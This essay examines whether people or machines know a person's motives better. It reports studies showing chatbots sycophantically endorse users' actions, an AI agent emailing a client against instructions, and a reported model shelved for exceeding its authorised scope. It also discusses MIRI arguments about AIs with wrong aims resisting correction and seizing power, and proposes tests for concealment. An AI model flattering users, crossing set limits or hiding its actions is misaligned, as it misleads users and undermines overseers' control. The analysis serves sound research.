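To show that a colleague or a machine knows Ana's motives better than she does, someone has to check both accounts against a standard independent of both. Psychologists have done this for personality traits such as anxiety and intelligence, but motives are harder to check.

### What friends see

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, the psychologist Simine Vazire (2010) tested when other people judge someone's personality better than that person does. She collected self-ratings from 165 participants and ratings of each by four friends and up to four strangers. She expected people to judge themselves best on traits that others can't easily observe, such as anxiety. She expected others to do better on traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves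 fairly.

To measure the traits independently, she gave participants an IQ test and watched who took charge in a group discussion with no leader. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants also gave a filmed two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then looked for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

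Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but friends judged the participants' intelligence and creativity more accurately. Participants and friends were about equally accurate on visible traits such as assertiveness and talkativeness. The study therefore supports the claim that others are better judges of value-laden traits, such as intelligence and creativity, but not the claim that they are better judges of visible ones.

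Accuracy here meant ranking people correctly. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire explains that friends rated participants more favorably than participants rated themselves, but the people friends rated highest did tend to score highest. Self-ratings of these traits were too high for some people and too low for others. An outside judge can therefore be biased and still rank people more accurately than their self-ratings do.

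A later paper, *Believing in one's abilities*, reports that the better judge depended on the ability. Other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence better than that person did, but people knew more than others did about their own ability to understand themselves and get on with others. Both people and their acquaintances had some insight into the person's creativity.

None of these traits is a motive, and Vazire's model gives conflicting predictions about motives. A wish for credit is internal, like anxiety, which should make Ana's own account more accurate, but it is also embarrassing, which should make her friends' account more accurate. Vazire thinks people usually know their own hopes, fears and preferences best, although they are unaware of some. She gives the example of bullies, who feel insecure and want to be liked but can't see how nasty their behaviour is. If she is right,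 a bully may know his motive better than his victims do while misjudging what he does to them.

### Judging personality from Facebook Likes

The best-known claim that a machine can judge personality better than humans can comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. In total, 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A statistical model learned which Facebook Likes went with which answers, then predicted the scores of people it had not learned from. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends.

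The difference is modest. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the model could correctly pick which of two people scored higher about 69% of the time, and a friend about 66%. The model also had an advantage over the friends, since it had learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how people who like certain things tend to describe themselves.

This comparison, like the survey test of the interview-based agents, treats people's own answers as correct, so it cannot show that the model knew people better than they knew themselves. A reviewer made a similar point on the website of Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, writing that the study showed that Likes can predict self-reports.

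Youyou and colleagues therefore also tested how well the judgments predicted other outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments predicted these better than the friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than the person's own questionnaire did. This is better evidence that a machine can know something about people that their self-descriptions leave out. But the computer's trait scores may also have reflected age, sex or politics, which people's Likes can reveal and which help to predict such outcomes. The scores could therefore have predicted better than the questionnaire without identifying any trait that the person denies.

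When a machine's prediction differs from a person's own account, the person may be right. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* compared the same Likes-based predictions with self-reports for 9,327 people, and interpreted how closely they matched as a measure of how authentically people presented themselves online. On that interpretation, a mismatch may mean that Ana's profile is misleading and her questionnaire answers are right.

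Language models can make such judgments without special training. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 and 600 people to rate the personalities of 226 public figures. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. However, the standard was public opinion, which much of the text about celebrities expresses, so the result shows that the model can reproduce these people's reputations. Private individuals are a harder test, and the digital twins described earlier predicted them only weakly.

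### Scoring motives in stories

Automated coding of implicit motives addresses the question more directly, because it is meant to detect needs that people may not report. It uses picture stories like McClelland's. Trained coders mark each sentence in these stories that expresses a need for power, achievement or affiliation (close relationships). If Ana sees a picture of a ship's captain and writes that the passengers fell silent when he spoke, a coder might mark that sentence for power.

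In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this on 85,028 sentences. A language model called RoBERTa turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which are then used to calculate the probability that the sentence expresses a given motive. A person's score is the sum of the probabilities for all her sentences, adjusted for how much she wrote.

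The researchers compared these scores with expert coding of stories that the models had not seen. They used an intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement:

| Motive | Models and expert coders | Expert coders with each other, in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Power | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Affiliation | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The right-hand column comes from other studies, with other stories and coders, so the table does not show that the models are better than experts. The models were also trained on stories from the same collection as the test stories, so they could have picked up its coders' habits. But agreement was also high on two smaller sets from elsewhere. When three new coders reviewed sentences where the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, they sided with the models in 85% of cases, so some of the models' apparent errors were probably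 mistakes by the original coders.

The models do less well with some material. In the supplement by Nilsson and colleagues, agreement on achievement is only about 0.2 for stories about a couple by a river or a nightclub, perhaps because people rarely mention achievement in them. The supplement also quotes a sentence describing an American election as a duel between two candidates. Two of the three new coders marked it for power, but the power model gave it a 5% probability. In *Motivational Computing*, Ring (2026) describes the same weakness in a newer model, which does poorly with idioms, metaphors and implied motives. Ring advises researchers to keep checking machine scores by hand.

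### Whether the coded motive is real

Suppose a model learned to reproduce palm readers' verdicts from photographs of hands. Close agreement would show that palm readers follow consistent rules, but not that palms reveal character. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* makes a similar criticism of a study that predicted personality from photographs of faces. The researchers had presented machine learning as a way to avoid unreliable human raters, but they trained their model on participants' ratings of themselves.

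When an automated system matches expert coders, that doesn't show that an implicit motive is real. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, 2026) tests three such systems on one set of stories and scores them against human codes. If the experts misread the stories, all three systems could score well by repeating the mistake.

Experiments provide evidence that motive coding scores respond to something motivational. Researchers put some participants in a situation meant to arouse a motive, for example by making them care about success, and check whether the motive appears more often in their stories. Nilsson and colleagues found that their models reproduced the results of two classic experiments of this kind. This evidence doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

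McClelland thought the scores predict what people later do, but that is a separate question. A machine that copies the coding will inherit whatever predictive power the coding has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert scores for power have a correlation of 0.3 with how often people take on visible roles over ten years. If machine scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the expert scores, and whatever they add or miss is unrelated to the roles, their correlation with the roles will be only 0.24. A high score also describes Ana's needs in general, so it cannot establish that a need for power was why she offered to review the report on Monday.

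### Models that take the user's side

A motive coder is not trained to please the person whose stories it scores. But if people prefer to hear that they acted well, training a chatbot on their ratings could favour flattering explanations over accurate ones. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on people who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment and also measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher,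 according to the paper's chart.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The forum had decided that each of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The result held up when the researchers used other people's judgments instead of the forum's. For statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates may differ for models in use in late 2026.

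In each experiment, some participants got an AI response that endorsed their side of a conflict and others got one that disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower the first group's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
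| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives with a chatbot, but eight exchanges were enough to produce them. There was no neutral comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more self-critical, rather than from endorsing replies making them more self-righteous. In both live and imagined conflicts, people rated the endorsing replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again.

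These experiments tested endorsement of people's actions, so applying the results to motives is an extrapolation. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she offered to help because she cares about the team. She would like the answer to be yes, and if her ratings of such answers shape the model's training, the model will learn to say yes. The endorsing replies in the experiments were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A similar reply to Ana could leave out what her colleagues think of her offers, which may be the best evidence that she is wrong about her motive.

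Sycophancy is a strong reason to distrust a chatbot that confirms someone's flattering account of herself, but a weaker reason to think that machines cannot detect motives, because developers can train a system to predict people's choices without asking them whether they like the predictions.

### Checking a motive that its holder denies

Suppose a machine concludes that Ana wants credit, and she insists that she wants to help. One way to test this is to forecast what she will do when the two motives should lead to different choices and acting on either requires some sacrifice. Choices that require no sacrifice are less useful because Ana can easily act in line with how she sees herself. Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008) provides a model for checking the forecasts. It compared people's ratings of their own behaviour, and ratings by people close to them, with four days of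 sound recordings from their everyday lives. The two sets of ratings were about equally accurate overall.

Someone could make a similar comparison for Ana by sending her five private requests for help, each taking an evening. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that her chance of accepting each one is 0.9 if she wants to help and 0.2 if she wants credit. If she accepts two and refuses three, that pattern is about 25 times as likely on the machine's account (she wants credit) as on hers (she wants to help).

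Such a result could still be misleading. Ana may have had a sick child that month, in which case all three refusals have the same cause and are weak evidence of what she wants. She may be afraid of her manager, which would also make her helpful in meetings but not in private. Or the machine may have learned that she refuses evening work without representing any motive. To rule out this last possibility, researchers could add a forecaster that uses only her past behaviour. If the machine predicts better than Ana's account but not better than this forecaster, it has shown knowledge of her habits. If it predicts better than both in situations that are new for her, the motive it attributes to her probably contributes to its accuracy.

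Ana's own account may also be harder to beat than critics of self-knowledge expect. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people choosing homes described their choices better than observers did. Youyou and colleagues came close to the right test when they compared how well a computer's judgments and people's self-ratings predicted outside outcomes, but they studied traits, not motives. Nobody has yet clearly shown that a machine can beat a person's own account by identifying a motive the person denies.

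The other possible standard is whether Ana later agrees. If she thinks about the machine's claim for a month and decides it was right, that seems like the best confirmation available, though not conclusive, because people can come to accept false accounts of themselves, as choice blindness shows. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on their judgments. Agreement with an unflattering claim is somewhat better evidence, because Ana has less reason to want it to be true.

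Researchers could measure how strongly a person's agreement supports the machine's claim by showing some people a motive that the machine had attributed to somebody else. If 70% of people accept the motive attributed to them and 65% accept a stranger's, agreement is almost no evidence that the machine is right. If only 20% accept a stranger's, agreement is much stronger evidence, although people might also accept a claim because it fits a false belief they already hold about themselves. Denial is weak evidence too. Vazire reports that small amounts of feedback rarely change how people see themselves, so a person might reject a correct claim as firmly as a false one.

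Her agreement would be more convincing if accepting the claim helped her predict her own behaviour. Before accepting it, she might expect to agree to most private requests for help and then refuse them. If she later predicts her refusals correctly, she has probably learned something about herself. But she may instead be refusing because the machine convinced her that she helps only for credit. To guard against this, researchers could record the machine's forecasts and test them before telling her what it concluded.

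## Understanding an intention and adopting it

Suppose a machine has correctly worked out that Ana wants credit. It could help her get noticed, or it could use that knowledge to sell her an overpriced course in public speaking. The machine represents her motive but may not have adopted it. Some of the people most worried about AI have long argued that the danger lies in this gap between understanding a motive and adopting it.

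### The genie that knows

In his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that a machine could understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still not be motivated to do it. He was answering a common argument for optimism, that any machine clever enough to be dangerous will understand an instruction such as "be friendly", so its makers only have to give the instruction.

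His argument depends on the order of events. Programmers have to give a machine its goals at the start, when it understands little and they cannot say exactly what they value. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the machine will keep pursuing them as it becomes more capable, even once it understands its makers well enough to know that they would have written the goals differently. It will decide what to do about this using its existing goals, which may give it no reason to change them. The programmers could tell it to adopt the right goals once it can understand them, but they would have to write that instruction too, in terms the early machine can follow.

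MIRI's 2017 research agenda compared understanding an intention without adopting it to people's attitude to evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them disapprove of contraceptives.

Bensinger's argument shows that a machine can understand an intention without adopting it. How often this happens depends on how developers build the machine, and Bensinger was imagining programmers who write the goals themselves. Developers of language models instead train a system that already knows a great deal about people.

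### Barnett's challenge

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished three problems: getting a machine to understand human values, specifying those values in a form that people can use, and getting the machine to care about them. He thought GPT-4 represented a lot of progress on the second problem. He did not claim that it had solved the third, and he agreed that MIRI had never thought the first was the hard part.

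Barnett used "specifying values" to mean having an explicit function that judges how good outcomes are about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A machine that merely understands values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or say nothing. But GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, so Barnett expected that developers could soon use a similar model as the function. MIRI's researchers had presented specifying values as difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect language models to make mistakes like the broom's.

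Barnett also reread Bensinger's essay. In Barnett's reading, the genie obeys its makers, but it pursues the objective they gave it too exactly and is indifferent only to what they meant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Yudkowsky said that the complexity of such wishes mattered because it makes them harder to get into a machine's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions is a different and much easier task.

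Other commenters thought the real disagreement was about timing. If a machine understands human values only once it is superintelligent, developers can't use that understanding to train it safely. Bensinger had conceded, in a passage that Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early. Stephen McAleese described one way developers already use this understanding. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to stand in for the people who rate answers. It starts as a copy of a language model, so it can draw on whatever that model has learned about people's values.

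One sceptic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. The answer may be sensible, but nothing makes a powerful machine act on it. Another commenter replied that, unlike a stranger on the phone, a language model can be part of the machine that acts. Yudkowsky's own objection was that he would not want a superintelligence to aim at predicting how people talk about morality. He would prefer aims such as keeping its impact low, which he thinks people's ordinary values don't include.

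Barnett seems right that developers now have a tool that Bensinger's programmers lacked, but Yudkowsky is right that having it doesn't show that a model cares about what it can describe. There is also a reason to expect knowledge to come more easily than the right aims. A false belief about people leads a model to make bad predictions, so training will tend to correct the belief. But if a model has the wrong aim and behaves well throughout training, nothing corrects the aim. Developers can penalise bad behaviour only where they can see it.

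Both sides agreed that a machine could come to know what people value, but they mostly meant that it could predict people's judgments. Someone who thinks understanding takes more than prediction could accept everything they agreed on and still deny that GPT-4 understands anyone.

### Safe motives that are not human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine has to adopt human values exactly, which would make it very hard to get one that knows these values to care about them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes caring about people in the right way as a narrow target. They argue that a superintelligence with only some human values would not produce a future that was partly good for people.

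The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that this applies to one kind of machine, one that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can and lets nobody stop it. He accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in such a machine, but he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build it. He thinks the aim should be a system that follows instructions safely, without deceiving people, resisting being switched off or seizing power.

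Such a system needs motives that apply to its actions more than to the state of the world. Carlsmith compares it to a person who refuses to lie. She asks whether what she is about to say is a lie, and if it is, she doesn't say it. She doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she will tell in her life. A safe assistant would similarly check whether an action follows its instructions. If Ana tells it not to email her client, it has to comply, but it doesn't have to share her hopes for the report.

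Carlsmith thinks an AI could obey reliably enough even if its reasons for obeying were quite strange. Image classifiers recognise cats differently from people and can be fooled by altered pictures that would fool no human, but they are reliable enough for many practical uses. He also thinks the concepts of "honesty" and "helpfulness" are more likely to shape a language model's motives because the model learns what they mean before developers train it to be honest and helpful. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept.

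Carlsmith's argument is more convincing for moderately capable systems than for very powerful ones, as he largely acknowledges. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money, and a system good at this may find harmful methods that its prohibitions don't cover. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop machines smarter than people from taking power. If he is right, adopting someone's intention requires less than sharing their values, but it still requires a motive that persists when obeying the instruction interferes with the task.

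### One request read six ways

A system that is willing to serve someone still needs something specific to follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. Suppose Ruth tells a shopping assistant, "Order my usual." Last week she bought groceries, a packet of cigarettes and a birthday cake for a friend. The last column gives some of Gabriel's objections.

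| What the assistant follows | What it might order | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Everything from last week, cake included | It takes her words too literally |
| Her expressed intentions | The groceries and the cigarettes | She may intend something misguided or harmful |
| Her revealed preferences | The same, plus a second packet, because she always goes back for one | People make choices that harm them, and many preferences fit the same choices |
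| Her informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, perhaps no cigarettes | Nobody can observe these, so the assistant has to correct the preferences it does observe |
| Her interests | Nicotine patches instead of cigarettes, whatever she wants | What is good for her may be unfair to somebody else |
| Values | Whatever it morally ought to order, by her standards or society's | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

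The second row is about intention in the sense of a plan. The assistant has to realise that the cake was for a particular occasion, which requires knowing something about how people live but not why Ruth smokes. Her motives matter in the fourth row. If she smokes mainly to cope with stress, she might prefer something else that helps. If she simply enjoys it, more information might not change her mind. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a rational and fully informed person can still want things that harm her.

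Gabriel favours the last option, in the form of principles that combine the others. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm others. An assistant that followed it would order Ruth's cigarettes, but it might hesitate if she asked for help smoking around her neighbour's baby. For most everyday requests, the instruction and the intention are enough, and where they are unclear, an assistant that treats the person as a partner can ask.

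### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version of the fourth option in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would work out what everyone would want under these conditions and act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not get him what he wants.

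Yudkowsky meant this for a machine with enormous power over humanity's future, not for a shopping assistant, and Barnett treats it as an ideal to hope for, not as a minimum standard of safety. Applying it to one person shows why acting on inferred motives is difficult. Fred would thank the machine for box B. But Ruth wishes she were a nonsmoker, so a machine that extrapolated her wishes might refuse to order her cigarettes, and she might be furious.

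The objection is that this is paternalistic. It is particularly strong when the machine acts on a motive that the person disavows. Suppose Ana says she only wants to improve the report, but her assistant concludes that she wants credit, so it copies in her manager. The assistant may be wrong about her. Even if it is right, she may know that she likes credit and have decided not to seek it this time. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Supplying the drug satisfies one of his desires at the expense of the one he identifies with. An assistant that serves Ana's hidden wish for credit may similarly work against her.

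Overriding a request is much easier to defend in some cases. Ruth could tell the assistant on Sunday not to order cigarettes on Friday, however much she begs. If it refuses on Friday, it is enforcing a decision she made herself. Correcting a factual mistake, as with Fred's boxes, is also different from correcting what someone wants. Accepting whatever people say about themselves has its own problems, since chatbots already tend to endorse users' flattering accounts. For most purposes, the assistant could use what it infers to ask a better question. It might ask Ana whether she would like her manager to see the comments, and she could say no.

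### Goals that users leave unstated

Current systems often fail at the more basic task of finding out what a user is trying to do. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models as travel agents. GPT-4o played the traveller, who began by naming only the trip and the bookings it required. The traveller revealed preferences indirectly, either when the model asked about the relevant topic or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wanted a direct flight might say she keeps a tight schedule and likes to minimise time in transit. The model could ask questions and search for options before choosing.

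The researchers ran the test twice, first allowing one choice for each booking and then allowing several. In the second version, a model succeeded if any of its choices was suitable. These are the results for the three best models:

| Model | Preferences revealed, one choice | Suitable bookings, one choice | Preferences revealed, several choices | Suitable bookings, several choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
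| GPT-4o | 27% | 36% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 33% | 37% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34% | 32% | 42% | 62% |

All three models made their choices without being told most of what the traveller wanted. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences, but the traveller revealed some of those only because the conversation had stalled. In the one-choice version, fewer than a third of the models' messages to the traveller drew out a preference.

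GPT-4o was told the fewest preferences of the three models but scored highest, at 73%, so a good outcome can be weak evidence of understanding. For each booking, there were apparently four suitable options and ten that matched the search but violated a preference. An agent that ignored preferences and picked at random from these 14 would be right 29% of the time with one choice and 67% of the time with three. By that standard, even 36% with one choice is not impressive. But the search tool sometimes returned corrupted results, so some of the models' failures did not come from misunderstanding the traveller. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

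Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, tested 16 models on needs that users imply but don't state. Their 198 dialogues contain 624 points at which a good assistant would do something unprompted. It might have to pick up a single hint, combine several, or offer something useful for what comes next after finishing a task. For example, if Ana asks for help with a slide and mentions that her presentation is on Friday, a good assistant might finish the slide and then offer to prepare likely questions. The models found this last kind difficult, and their scores on six standard benchmarks were poor predictors of how well they did it, so general capability does not seem to guarantee this sort of helpfulness. But the test doesn't score noticing a need separately from acting on it, so it can't distinguish a model that notices Ana's presentation and offers nothing from one that misses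 it.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates asking about a goal from identifying it. A robot knows only some of a person's goals, such as putting one block on top of another, and the person's plan contains clues to the rest. The researchers first checked whether a language model in the robot's position would ask about the hidden goals without being told to. They then told it to name all the person's goals, regardless of what it had asked. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and no extra ones, and the models' success varied. A model that never asked about the goals but named them correctly may still have understood the person well enough.

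### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

The model may have known the limits and ignored them, like Bensinger's genie, but there are other possible explanations for exceeding an authorised scope. Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to finish a report using her files and tells it not to contact the client. Some figures are missing, and the agent emails the client for them. It may have interpreted "contact" to mean phoning. It may have understood the limit but lost track of it after three hours of work. Or it may have represented the limit accurately throughout and given more weight to finishing the report. All three explanations fit the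 email, just as several explanations of Ruth fit the same packet of cigarettes.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar ambiguity in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another supplement to their book. ChatGPT has encouraged some users' delusions, although it says that doing so is harmful and unethical when asked in general terms. They suggest that it may have trouble accessing this knowledge six hours into a conversation, or may be pursuing something other than the user's good. They find the second kind of explanation more plausible but accept that they are speculating. Asking a model about its limits in a fresh conversation therefore can't settle which explanation is right, because the model may not use the knowledge it shows there when it acts.

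### Misunderstood or disregarded

Researchers could test this better by pausing Ana's agent just before it acts, making a copy, and asking the copy whether it may email the client. The original would then continue without having seen the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they do this in 100 runs. The copy states the limit correctly in 80 runs and incorrectly in 20, and the original emails the client in 20 runs overall. If 18 of those 20 emails come from runs where the copy was wrong, misunderstanding explains most of the failures. If 16 come from runs where the copy was right, the agent breaks the rule 20% of the time whether or not its copy can state it, so misunderstanding explains very little.

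The copy might still have remembered the limit only because someone asked. To check this, researchers could remind the original of the limit just before it acts. If it keeps emailing the client at the same rate, it is probably disregarding what Ana said. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because a reminder can help someone who forgot a limit or put pressure on someone who was tempted to ignore it.

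Concealment would be stronger evidence, because an agent that thinks it has permission has no reason to delete the email afterwards or leave it out of its summary for Ana. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could also look for a representation of the limit and check whether it is active when the agent sends the email. They could then strengthen that representation and see whether the agent complies.

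Even a clear finding that the agent knew the limit and crossed it would not settle whether it had adopted Ana's intention. The agent might have aims that conflict with hers, or it might have adopted her intention but be bad at sticking to it, like a weak-willed smoker trying to quit. Developers would need to know which, because better training in carrying out instructions could fix the second problem but make the first harder to detect.
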